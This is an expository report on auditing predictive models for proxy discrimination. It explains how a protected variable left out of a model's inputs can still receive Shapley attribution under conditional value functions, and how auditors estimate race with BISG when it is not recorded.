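# Measuring the influence of a protected variable that a model does not use

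## Why a model can depend on a variable it never receives

Lenders, insurers, employers and courts use predictive models to estimate what a person will do, for example whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will commit another crime. A model takes inputs about the person, such as income or the number of past arrests, and returns an output, usually a score or a yes-or-no recommendation. Law or ethics restricts decisions based on certain characteristics, including race and sex, which are called protected variables. The simplest way to respect the restriction is to leave the protected variable out of the inputs. It is then an unused variable, meaning that changing it alone does not change the output.

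A model's outputs can depend on a protected variable even when it is left out of the inputs. A credit file may omit race but include address, school and employment history, each of which carries some information about race. To measure how far the outputs still depend on race, an auditor has to include race in the analysis, though not in the model. The auditor adds race to the predictors under study, which are the variables among which the explanation of an output is divided, and measures how much knowing race shifts the expected output.

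### A lender that never sees group

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants, half from group A and half from group B, who live in the north or the south of a city. The lender approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. Its files record each applicant's district but not their group.

| | North (approved) | South (refused) | Applicants | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
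| Group B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

The rule treats everyone in a district the same, so the ten members of group B who live in the north get loans and the ten members of group A who live in the south do not. The approval rate is still 80% for group A and 20% for group B, entirely because of where people live. Guessing an applicant's group from their district alone would be right 80% of the time. District is therefore a proxy, an input the model uses that carries information about a protected variable.

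Researchers call deleting the protected variable "fairness through unawareness". According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), this fails because other features redundantly encode the deleted variable. A single feature may reveal it, as when a name on a résumé reveals gender, or a combination may, as with a browsing history. Combinations are the harder problem because the modeler can't remove the information by deleting one column. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, describes models that use hundreds or thousands of features to sort people into categories that can closely track race or sex without naming either.

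Lending by neighborhood has a long history in the United States, where it is called redlining. The practice began before the federal government adopted it. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, redlined from the start of its operations in 1934. Its staff held that no loan could be economically sound in certain neighborhoods, which in practice were those where Black families lived. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned the racially motivated form of redlining (Federal Reserve History, *Redlining*). Writers on algorithms differ on whether the word covers only deliberate discrimination, a distinction that would not change the invented lender's table. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) reserves it for deliberate exploitation of the link between place and race, while *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz,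 Perello and Mishra, 2022) also applies it to banks that did the same thing unintentionally.

A similar case in Massachusetts involved the applicant's college rather than a district. Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, used a scorecard to score refinancing applications, and until September 2017 one item on it was the average default rate at the applicant's college. The item produced a subscore that counted toward the total, and a higher total brought a better interest rate. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the item was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. Earnest denied this in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the matter. The office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reports that Earnest nevertheless paid and agreed not to use the variable.

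### What makes an input a proxy

Correlation with a protected variable is weak grounds for calling a feature a proxy. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, warns that there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature. Tschantz compared existing definitions and broke them into elements. The invented lender shows the simplest elements. District can be used to recreate group with 80% accuracy. The lender uses only district, so group plays no direct part in the decision. The decisions are still associated with group, which Tschantz calls the bottom-line impact.

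The table does not show why the lender uses district. Suppose the lender's only branch is in the north and it lends only to people who can visit. Every number would stay the same, but district would no longer stand in for anything. This would matter a great deal to Prince and Schwarcz. Their paper, *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), treats proxy discrimination as a subset of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. On Tschantz's reading, a practice belongs to that subset only if the disparity it produces is at least part of why it is useful to the firm.

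American credit regulation has recently moved toward examining why outcomes differ between groups. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that removes the "effects test" from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and denies that the Act recognizes liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Neutral criteria can still be challenged if they are designed to "function as proxies for protected characteristics" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If the rule stands, a gap of 80% against 20% will matter less under the Act than evidence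 about the role of district in the model.

### How training shifts the effect onto another input

A model can end up with a proxy that nobody chose. When a model lacks a variable that helps to predict the outcome, the inputs correlated with that variable absorb part of its effect, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias. In a small example from Grabowicz and colleagues, loan clerks set interest rates by salary and race. A model trained on their decisions reproduces their rule if race is among its inputs. If race is left out, the model gives zip code, which the clerks never used, a weight equal to its correlation with race, provided that salary is unrelated to both and all the variables have the same spread.

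Suppose that clerks used to charge the invented applicants in group A one percentage point below a base rate and those in group B one point above it, wherever they lived. The lender now fits a model to those old rates with district as the only input. In the north, 80% of applicants had the discount and 20% had the surcharge, so the model charges everyone there the average, 0.6 points below the base rate. It charges southerners 0.6 points above it. District had no effect of its own on the clerks' rates, but the model's rates differ by 1.2 points between districts, which is 60% of the 2-point difference the clerks applied between groups. The average gap between the groups shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, and the ten members of group A in the south now pay a surcharge instead of getting a discount.

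Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, state the general relation. Write $X$ for the permitted inputs, $D$ for the protected variable and $\mu(X,D)$ for the best prediction from both. When $D$ falls into categories, the best prediction from $X$ alone is

$$\mu(X)=\sum_{d}\mu(X,d)\,P(D=d\mid X).$$

The last factor is an inference about the protected variable from the permitted inputs. In the example, it is the 80% and the 20%. This inference is implicit in the best prediction without $D$, even though no line of the model's code performs it as a separate step.

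However, if $\mu(X,d)$ is the same for every $d$, inferring the protected variable from $X$ does not affect the prediction. Lindholm and colleagues construct such a case with two permitted inputs, whose correlations with the protected variable are 0.1 and 0.9. The expected insurance claim equals the first input, so the price is the same with or without the protected variable. They call this price non-discriminatory, although it still varies with the protected variable. The same might be true of the invented lender, if repayment depended on district and group added nothing further. The model would then not be using district as a proxy for group, but this would not explain why repayment differs between the districts, and the refusals would be just as concentrated in group B.

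One check is to train the model with and without the protected variable and see whether the suspected proxy loses weight when the variable is available. Tschantz points out that this can mislead. Ridge regression, a common fitting method that discourages large weights, can give two equally useful inputs a weight of 0.5 each when both are available, and give either one a weight of 1 when it appears alone. Each input then looks like a proxy for the other. The check also requires retraining the model, which an outside auditor usually can't do.

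### Four meanings of "important"

Whether group is important to the invented lender depends on what "important" means. *Variable importance and explainable AI* (Owen, 2022) describes three older meanings and adds a fourth.

A variable may be important because it causes the real outcome. Membership of group B might affect repayment, for instance through wages, but we can't check this with the lender's table because it contains no repayments. A variable may also be important because omitting it worsens prediction. Group was important in this sense for modeling the clerks' old rates, because a model with group predicts the discounts and surcharges perfectly, while district alone accounts for only 36% of their variation.

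Another way to measure dependence is to change the variable and see whether the output changes. Changing a southern applicant's group from B to A does not change the lender's decision to refuse the loan. By this measure, an unused variable always has zero importance, whatever the approval rates. Mase and colleagues object that any model would then pass as fair merely by not taking the protected variable as an input.

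Finally, the variable may help predict the output. Someone who knows nothing about an applicant should put the chance of approval at 50%, then revise it to 20% on learning that the applicant belongs to group B, or to 80% for group A. The audit measures this kind of importance, which Owen calls the "fourth importance". Swisher proposes a legal test based on a related principle. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the invented lender's decision and the applicant's group is about 0.28 bits, where 1 bit would mean that the decision completely revealed the group.

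Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) observe in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* that importance in one sense need not imply importance in another. Experiments cannot settle which sense is right, because the four answers differ even for the invented lender, whose rule is completely known. Owen concedes that a method built on the informational sense can detect redlining but can also produce false positives. In the insurance example, the protected variable contributes nothing to the best price, but learning it would still reveal a little about that price.

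This report's way of giving an unused variable a share of the explanation comes from three papers by Mase, of Hitachi, and Owen and Seiler, of Stanford University. Their 2019 paper introduced cohort Shapley, which uses the average outputs of people who resemble the person under study, and their 2021 paper applied it to fairness in COMPAS, a criminal risk score. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) give the plainest instruction, to include the unused variable "in the set of predictors under study".

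### Dividing an output among variables

How much an auditor learns from group depends on what the auditor already knows, because there are usually other predictors under study and their information overlaps. Group moves the estimate by 30 points if the auditor learns it first, but adds nothing if the auditor already knows the district, which settles the decision. The usual way to deal with the order is the Shapley value, which averages what a predictor adds over all the orders in which the auditor could learn the predictors. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members.

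Owen illustrates it with a team of three that earns 15 million dollars. Each member alone would earn 4 million. Members 1 and 2 together would earn 9 million, 1 and 3 would earn 10 million, and 2 and 3 would earn 11 million. The members can join the team in six orders. Member 1 joins first in two of them and last in two others, adding 4 million each time. In the remaining two, member 1 joins second, adding 5 million after member 2 and 6 million after member 3. These six amounts total 27 million, so member 1 receives their average, 4.5 million. The same calculation gives 5 million to member 2 and 5.5 million to member 3.

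In an audit the variables take the place of the team members. A value function $v(u)$ takes the place of the earnings: it gives the expected output when the auditor knows only the variables in the set $u$ about a person. With $d$ predictors under study, the attribution to variable $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{u\,\not\ni\,j}\binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\bigl[v(u\cup\{j\})-v(u)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every set $u$ of the other variables, including the empty set. The bracket contains what $j$ adds to that set, and the factor in front of it, together with $1/d$, gives every order of arrival equal weight. Shapley showed that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

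- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the expected output with every predictor known and the average output with none known.
- Symmetry: two variables that add equal amounts to every set of the others receive equal attributions.
- Dummy: a variable that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

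Mase and colleagues find symmetry and dummy compelling and additivity more open to debate. They think the real disagreements are over the value function, which the auditor must choose because the axioms don't specify it. That choice determines whether an unused variable is a dummy. For the invented lender, group is a dummy under an interventional value function, which fixes the known inputs and draws the others independently of them, but not under a conditional one, which averages the outputs for people who share the known values.

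## Deciding whether an unused variable may receive importance

The auditor first has to decide what it means to know only some of a person's variables. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the person's own values and $X$ for the values of someone picked at random from the population. When the auditor knows only the variables in a set $u$, the others, written $-u$, still need values before the model can produce an output. The two value functions fill them in differently:

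$$v_{\text{cond}}(u)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_u=x_u\right],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(u)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_u,X_{-u})\right].$$

The conditional value function draws the unknown values from people who share the person's known values, while the interventional value function draws them from everyone. The conditional function is sometimes called "observational" and the interventional function "marginal." The two give the same result when the variables are independent of one another.

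Suppose the auditor knows only that one of the invented lender's applicants belongs to group B. The conditional value is the approval rate of group B, 20%. For the interventional value, the auditor pairs group B with the districts of all 100 applicants, half of whom live in the north, and gets 50%, the same as with no information. Once the auditor knows the district, both value functions give the actual decision, so knowing the group changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the auditor can learn group and district gives group an attribution of −15 percentage points under the conditional value function and 0 under the interventional one.

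The zero holds for any unused variable $j$. The model's output is the same whether $j$ takes the person's own value or a stranger's, so for every set $u$ that leaves out $j$,

$$v_{\text{int}}(u\cup\{j\})=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_u,x_j,X_r)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_u,X_j,X_r)\right]=v_{\text{int}}(u),$$

where $r$ stands for the remaining variables. Learning $j$ adds nothing to any set, so the dummy axiom makes its attribution zero, however closely $j$ tracks the model's real inputs. Under the conditional value function, learning $j$ changes which people enter the average. It adds something whenever their average output differs.

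Popular software returns the zero without warning. An auditor who adds race to the data and runs KernelSHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values, will get zero for race if the model ignores it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*) point out that KernelSHAP's inventors, Lundberg and Lee, defined their target with conditional expectations in 2017 but estimated it as if the variables were independent. TreeSHAP, a faster program for models built from decision trees, can estimate conditional expectations, but it takes them from the trees, which contain no information about variables outside the model (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). Only two of the eight methods that Mase and colleagues compare can give importance to an unused variable.

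### Two correlated variables, one of them unused

The smallest case has a model $f=X_1$ and an unused variable $X_2$. Both variables are standard normal, meaning bell-shaped with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. With nothing known, the expected output is 0. Knowing $x_1$ settles the output. Someone who knows only $x_2$ should expect $X_1$ to be $\rho x_2$, so the conditional value function takes these values:

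$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=x_1,\quad v(\{2\})=\rho x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=x_1.$$

In one of the two orders $X_2$ comes first and adds $\rho x_2$. In the other it comes after $X_1$ and adds nothing. Therefore

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(\rho x_2-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=\frac{\rho x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_1=x_1-\frac{\rho x_2}{2}.$$

This is a special case of a formula in Rozenfeld's *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) for linear models with two inputs, with a weight of 1 on $X_1$ and 0 on $X_2$.

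To describe a whole population rather than one person, the auditor can divide up the variance of the output. The value of a set of variables is the share of the variance that they explain. $X_1$ explains all of it, with or without $X_2$, and $X_2$ alone explains $\rho^2$. The same averaging gives $X_2$ a share of $\tfrac12\rho^2+\tfrac12(1-1)=\rho^2/2$ and leaves $1-\rho^2/2$ for $X_1$. Iooss and Prieur (2017) derived these shares in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* and remarked that an input that a model does not use can have a non-zero effect.

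| Correlation $\rho$ | Attribution to $X_2$ if $x_2=1$ | Attribution to $X_2$ if $x_2=2$ | $X_2$'s share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |

The unused variable's share of the variance grows with the square of $\rho$, so a weak correlation gives it little. Even a perfect correlation gives it only half, because the Shapley value splits the shared information equally between the two variables.

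The attribution to $X_2$ also does not depend on the person's own $x_1$. For someone with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$ when $\rho=0.8$, the output is 1, well above average, yet $X_2$ receives −0.4 and $X_1$ receives 1.4. Likewise, the lender approved the ten members of group B who live in the north, but group still has an attribution of −15 points for each of them.

### Arguments that the attribution should be zero

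Shapley's dummy axiom is a condition on the value function. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) applies the condition to the model. This stronger axiom requires a variable to get zero if changing it never changes $f$, whatever the values of the others. Conditional attributions violate this axiom, sometimes by a large amount. In one of the paper's examples, the model is $f=y^2$ and a second variable, $x$, is unused. Almost everyone has $x=1$ and a $y$ of 1 or 2, in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. One rare case has $x=5$ and $y=5$, and an output of 25. Either value alone identifies that case, so the difference of 22.5 is split equally and the unused variable gets 11.25.

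Janzing and colleagues explain that Shapley's own axiom still holds, because the value function changes when the auditor learns $x$, even though the model's output does not depend on $x$. They add that people who use these methods care about the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi's worry is partly about fairness. Even if a model obeys a rule against using some variable, a large attribution to that variable could convince an auditor that the model is sensitive to it. They also fitted a linear model of disease progression to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available variables, but the other seven still received non-zero conditional attributions.

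The diabetes result is weaker evidence of indirect influence than it looks. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact values, each variable alone identifies that patient, so all the variables get equal attributions. Some of the attribution to the seven unused variables may therefore reflect sparse data rather than correlation. The warning about fairness is sound, because the −15 points do not prove that the invented lender looks at group. They can still be read as a measure of what group reveals about the decision.

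An example in *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) should trouble an auditor more. A moving company's model recommends every man and no women, and ignores whether the applicant lifts well. In the data, 10% of applicants are women who lift poorly, 40% are men who lift poorly and 50% are men who lift well, so the average output is 0.9. Learning either that an applicant is a man or that the applicant lifts well raises the expected output to 1, because all the good lifters are men. The conditional value function therefore gives sex and lifting 0.05 each for a man who lifts well, while the interventional one gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0. Merrick and Taly object that the equal attributions hide the model's reliance on sex alone.

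Kumar and colleagues summarize this position as the view that indirect influence is paradoxical. The example does show a drawback of the conditional value function. When the model uses a protected variable directly, a variable that merely correlates with it receives part of the protected variable's attribution. The same equal sharing that helps to reveal redlining can therefore understate open discrimination.

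#### The causal objection

Janzing and colleagues base their case for the interventional value function on a distinction between a person's true features and the inputs that someone types into the algorithm. Normally the two coincide, but one can imagine typing in something else. Changing one input leaves the other inputs as they were, because nothing inside the computer connects them. The proper comparison therefore fixes the chosen inputs and lets the others vary as they do in the population. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value that someone has set rather than observed,

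$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_u=x_u)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_u,X_{-u})\right].$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. The argument is attractive because we need to assume only that the inputs cause the output, and nothing about how income, address and race affect one another in the world.

However, this is also why the argument can't settle the matter for redlining. The invented lender's form has no box for group, so group gets zero importance regardless of who the applicants are. Group is linked to refusal through where people live, but the argument doesn't cover that link because it arises outside the computer.

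Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound. With two variables, there are two simple causal stories: $X_1$ influences $X_2$, or $X_2$ influences $X_1$. Each story implies revealing the cause before its effect. Rozenfeld shows that the conditional Shapley value averages the attributions from these two stories. On this reading, anyone who uses it assumes causation in both directions merely because the variables are correlated.

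The arithmetic is right. If group influences where the lender's applicants live, then group comes first and receives the full −30 points. If district somehow influenced group, group would come second and receive 0. The conditional attribution of −15 is the average of the two. But that average can also be read without any causal claim, as the mean change in an auditor's estimate over the two orders in which the auditor might learn the facts. Rozenfeld's criticism rules out reporting −15 points as the causal effect of group. I don't think it rules out the informational reading, although it does show that the −15 depends on weighting both orders equally.

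An auditor who is confident about the direction of causation could average only over orders that place causes before their effects, as Frye and coauthors propose. Kumar and colleagues consider this method's sensitivity to the auditor's prior causal knowledge a serious limitation.

### Shapley's joke and an index that avoids it

Engineers met the same problem in sensitivity analysis, the study of which uncertain inputs drive the output of a numerical model. They want to find inputs they can safely fix at a single value, and giving an irrelevant input a positive share of the variance makes such inputs harder to find. They call the problem "Shapley's joke", and *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the two-variable normal example above. According to *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global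 sensitivity analysis* (Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2023), other authors call it "correlation distortion" or a violation of the "exclusion property".

Herin and colleagues designed proportional marginal effects to return zero in these cases. Their index differs from the Shapley value in two ways. It starts from what the explanation loses when a variable is removed, and it divides the variance in proportion to those losses instead of equally. With two variables, let $w_i$ be the share of variance that nobody can explain once variable $i$ is gone. Then

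$$\text{PME}_i=\frac{w_i}{w_1+w_2}.$$

In the normal example, removing $X_2$ loses no explained variance, because $X_1$ still explains everything, so $w_2=0$. Removing $X_1$ leaves only the $\rho^2$ that $X_2$ can explain, so the loss is $w_1=1-\rho^2$. Unless the correlation is perfect, $X_1$ therefore receives 100% of the variance and $X_2$ receives none. It is essential to start from these losses, because an index that divided the variance in proportion to what each variable explains alone would still give $X_2$ a share of $\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$.

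With more variables, the index averages over all the orders, as the Shapley value does, but weights them unequally. Herin and colleagues prove that every unused variable gets zero and every other variable gets a positive share, provided that no variable is an exact function of the others. They illustrate the result with the model $X_1+X_2$ and an unused $X_3$ that has correlation $\rho$ with $X_1$ alone. At $\rho=0.8$, the Shapley shares of the variance are 34% for $X_1$, 50% for $X_2$ and 16% for $X_3$, while the proportional marginal effects are 50%, 50% and 0%.

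In an audit, the index would be more useful alongside the Shapley value than in place of it, because its zero for race would be as uninformative as the interventional one. Herin and colleagues recommend reading the two indices together. A zero proportional marginal effect with a positive Shapley share marks a variable that the model does not need but that is linked to the output through other inputs. For the invented lender, district has a Shapley share of 82% and group 18%, while the proportional marginal effects are 100% and 0. Together, these results describe redlining rather well. Foucault and colleagues also found the indices complementary when they applied both to an eight-input software model that estimates radiation doses from CT scans.

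Proportional marginal effects also do not directly apply to explaining a single decision. They divide the variance across a population, and Herin and colleagues' construction requires a value function that never decreases as variables are added, but the expected output for one person can rise or fall as each variable becomes known.

### Arguments for a non-zero attribution

Kumar and colleagues call this disagreement the "indirect influence debate". They place Merrick and Taly on one side and, on the other, Adler and coauthors, whose auditing procedure assumes that a model can obtain a variable's information from the remaining variables. If district can be used to predict group, then the lender's rule has access to some of the information in group, even though group is not an input. Kumar and colleagues observe that the conditional value function fits this principle, because a variable that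 helps to predict the unknown inputs can change the expected output.

The argument shows that the information is available to the model, but not that the model uses it. The conditional attribution goes further than Adler's premise because it is zero if the available information makes no difference to the outputs. Suppose the invented lender ignored district and approved applicants by coin toss. District would still predict group with 80% accuracy, but group's expected attribution would be zero.

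Mase and colleagues acknowledge that giving importance to a variable outside the model is controversial, but they consider the ability to do so desirable, and essential for an audit of race. Their method makes this optional. An auditor can leave group out of the predictors under study to explain the lender's rule, or include it to examine the rule's consequences.

Their other argument is that the interventional value function can evaluate the model on impossible people. It fills in one person's unknown values with another person's, which can produce someone who finished high school before being born, or who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. In hospital data, it can produce a patient whose average oxygen level is below their minimum. Rozenfeld, who favors the interventional approach, gives the example of someone under 16 with a driver's license. Kumar and colleagues show that such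 cases are almost unavoidable in some models. If a third input is the product of the first two, fixing the first two and drawing the third at random will nearly always give a value that is not their product.

The model has learned little or nothing about people who could not exist, so its outputs for them are guesses. Those guesses enter the averages and alter the attributions for real people. Explanations that rely on these outputs can also be misleading, since the model may behave differently on impossible people than on real ones. Mase and colleagues conclude that users cannot trust explanations based on such data. Rozenfeld replies that the problem comes from sparse data or poor extrapolation, and that analysts can often fix it at least partly.

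Mase and colleagues' objection that the interventional value function queries the model about impossible people does not show that race should receive importance. The interventional attribution to an unused variable is exactly zero even when every query describes a plausible person. The objection, if correct, weakens the interventional value function as an account of the variables that the model does use. The case for including race therefore depends on the information argument.

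*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that revises the dummy axiom again. A variable must receive zero only if neither the model nor the density of the data (how common each combination of values is) depends on it. For the invented lender, the density depends on group, because 40 of the southern applicants belong to group B and only 10 to group A. This axiom therefore allows group a non-zero attribution but does not require one.

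### Body mass index in a mortality model

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give the most direct demonstration on real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Their linear model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict whether each of 25,535 people in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), an American health survey, would die within five years. They deliberately left out body mass index, then compared the attributions under both value functions.

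In a linear model, a variable's interventional attribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. Body mass index has no weight in this model, so its attribution was zero for everyone. Chen and colleagues then computed conditional attributions for the four inputs alone. Correlation made these slightly different from the interventional ones. When they added body mass index to the attribution as a fifth variable, without changing the model, it gained importance and the other variables lost some.

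Chen and colleagues noted that conditional attributions are relevant to discrimination because they can detect when a linear model depends implicitly on a sensitive variable that its makers excluded. They added that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also identify proxies for the excluded variable.

The experiment shows that the effect occurs in ordinary data, but it tested the method under favorable conditions. To calculate the conditional expectations, Chen and colleagues assumed that all the variables followed a joint normal distribution. That assumption may be tolerable for body measurements, but it makes little sense for race, which is categorical, so an auditor would need another way to estimate the averages. Adding a predictor also changes the whole explanation, which is why the other variables lost importance. The attributions have to add up to the same total, so anything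 that body mass index receives must be offset elsewhere.

### Does "true to the model or true to the data" settle it?

Chen and colleagues propose settling the dispute by choosing the value function to suit the purpose. They recommend the interventional value function for explaining a particular model, so that the attributions are "true to the model", and the conditional one for learning about the world, so that they are "true to the data". They illustrate the first purpose with a rejected borrower who wants to know what to change, and support this example with an experiment on LendingClub loans.

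Their example of the second comes from cancer research. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. A model that selects a few variables from each correlated cluster may pick a gene that doesn't affect the response in place of one that does. Conditional attributions spread credit across the cluster, and ranking the genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional attributions.

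An audit for redlining fits neither description well. The auditor is studying the lender's model, rather than nature as the cancer researchers are, and would want the audit even if the model's predictions were very inaccurate. But the auditor also wants to know how the model's decisions affect a particular population, which depends on the data as well as the model.

If the invented lender keeps its rule but both groups are spread evenly over the districts, with 25 applicants in each cell of the table, the approval rate becomes 50% for both groups. The conditional attribution to group then changes from −15 points to 0, even though the model is the same. The interventional attribution is 0 in both cases. If the audit is about who gets loans, only the conditional attribution reflects the change that matters.

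Suppose instead that segregation is complete, with all of group A in the north and all of group B in the south. One lender refuses everyone in the south and another refuses everyone in group B, so they make identical decisions. For a refused applicant, the conditional value function gives district and group −25 points each, whichever lender made the decision. The interventional value function gives all −50 points to district for the first lender and to group for the second. A court that needs to know whether a lender used group could learn this from the interventional attributions but not from the conditional ones.

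So the choice depends on the question, as Chen and colleagues say, but the questions in an audit are more specific than their slogan suggests:

| Audit question | What answers it | Answer for a member of group B in the original table |
|---|---|---|
| If someone altered the applicant's recorded group and nothing else, would the output change? | Interventional value function | No: attribution of 0 |
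| Among actual applicants, how much does knowing group shift the expected output? | Conditional value function | 30 points downward if learned first; attribution of −15 |
| Would the decision have differed if the applicant had belonged to group A all along? | A causal model of how group affects the inputs | The table cannot tell |

Later work has mostly refined these distinctions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) still presents both value functions as common approaches. *cc-Shapley* (2026) combines them by setting the accompanying variables by intervention and then conditioning on the variable of interest. This generally requires a causal model, which few auditors of a lender will have.

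Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offer the most useful restatement by asking what it would mean for a variable to be irrelevant. They show that different standards of fairness imply different answers. Demographic parity, which requires equal distributions of outputs across groups, treats a protected variable as irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the output. Counterfactual fairness treats it as irrelevant if intervening on it would not change the output's distribution. A third standard treats it as irrelevant if the model does not use it. The invented lender meets the third standard but fails demographic parity, so an auditor has to say which standard the audit tests.

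Raskutti and colleagues also caution that the dummy axiom does not work in reverse. A variable can receive zero attribution because it raises the expected output when it joins some sets and lowers it when it joins others, and these contributions cancel. A conditional attribution of zero to race would therefore not prove that race and the output are unrelated, so the auditor should also look at the approval rates.

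If a model never receives race, the auditor can get the interventional answer from the list of inputs, without any data on applicants. Unlike the interventional value function, the conditional one can detect redlining, but it averages over people of the same race, so the auditor has to know or estimate each applicant's race, which the invented lender's files do not record.

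## Obtaining the protected variable when the decision-maker did not record it

Many real lenders, like the invented one, have no record of the protected variable. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, and most states do not record it when people register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026). The auditor then has to get the protected variable from another source or estimate it, and any errors in it affect the attributions.

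### Sources of labels

Recorded data are the first choice. Many US mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, so an auditor of a mortgage model can start from the loan files. Self-reported race also has an advantage over most estimates because it is not inferred from the applicant's address, which the model may also use.

Without such records, the auditor can survey the applicants. A representative sample is enough to estimate averages by group, but people with a grievance may be more or less willing to answer than others. Suppose all the invented lender's approved applicants reply but only half of the refused ones do. The approval rates among those who reply are 89% for group A and 33% for group B, instead of 80% and 20%. Both rates are much too high, although the gap of 56 points is close to the true gap of 60.

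An auditor can find out applicants' race without asking them by linking their files to another source. Some states record race on their voter rolls, which the auditor can match to applicants by name and address. This gives self-reported race, but only for applicants who are registered to vote and correctly matched. If unregistered applicants are refused more often, the linked sample will misstate the approval rates.

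Estimating the protected variable takes only a name and an address, which a lender already has, so it covers nearly everyone at little cost. But the estimates can be inaccurate. An auditor who can also afford a small survey could use it to check them, which seems a better use of the money than relying on either source alone.

### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial makeup of the place where a person lives, usually a census block or tract, and revises it using the person's surname. Write $r$ for race, $s$ for surname and $g$ for place. Bayes' rule gives

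$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(s\mid r)\,P(r\mid g)}{\sum_{r'}P(s\mid r')\,P(r'\mid g)}.$$

Both probabilities on the right come from census tables. Suppose the north of the invented city is 80% group A and 20% group B, like the lender's northern applicants, and that a certain surname belongs to 1 in 1,000 members of group A and 6 in 1,000 members of group B. For a northerner with that surname, the calculation is:

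| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of northern residents | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Share of the group with this surname | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Product | 0.0008 | 0.0012 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.0020 | 40% | 60% |

Based on the address alone, the northerner was more likely to belong to group A, but adding the surname makes group B more likely. In the south, where 20% of residents belong to group A and 80% to group B, the same surname gives a 96% probability of group B. A variant called BIFSG adds the first name as another factor. If the northerner's first name is twice as common in group B as in group A, the probability of group B rises from 60% to 75%.

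Multiplying the factors in this way assumes that surname and location are independent among people of the same race, as Greengard and Gelman (2023) state in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*. This assumption is doubtful for broad categories such as "Asian", which covers people of Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese descent, who have different surnames and often live in different places. Greengard and Gelman therefore add counts of surnames by location from state voter files, along with the racial makeup of each state's registered voters.

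*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census often undercounts racial minorities, and that its surname files omit many minority surnames because too few people have them. BISG also reportedly works less well for younger people. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which concerns LinkedIn members, suggests that this may be because the 2010 census data are old.

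### What random errors do to the gap

Suppose the auditor has a label, A or B, for each of the invented lender's applicants, but 20% of the labels in each group are wrong at random. The 50 people labeled A then consist of 40 members of group A, of whom the lender approved 80%, and 10 members of group B, of whom it approved 20%. The lender therefore approved 32 + 2 = 34 of them, or 68%. The same calculation gives 32% for the people labeled B, so the measured gap is 36 points, while the true gap is 60.

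Learning the label B first now lowers the expected output by 18 points instead of 30, so the attribution to group, averaged over the two orders, also shrinks, from −15 points to −9.

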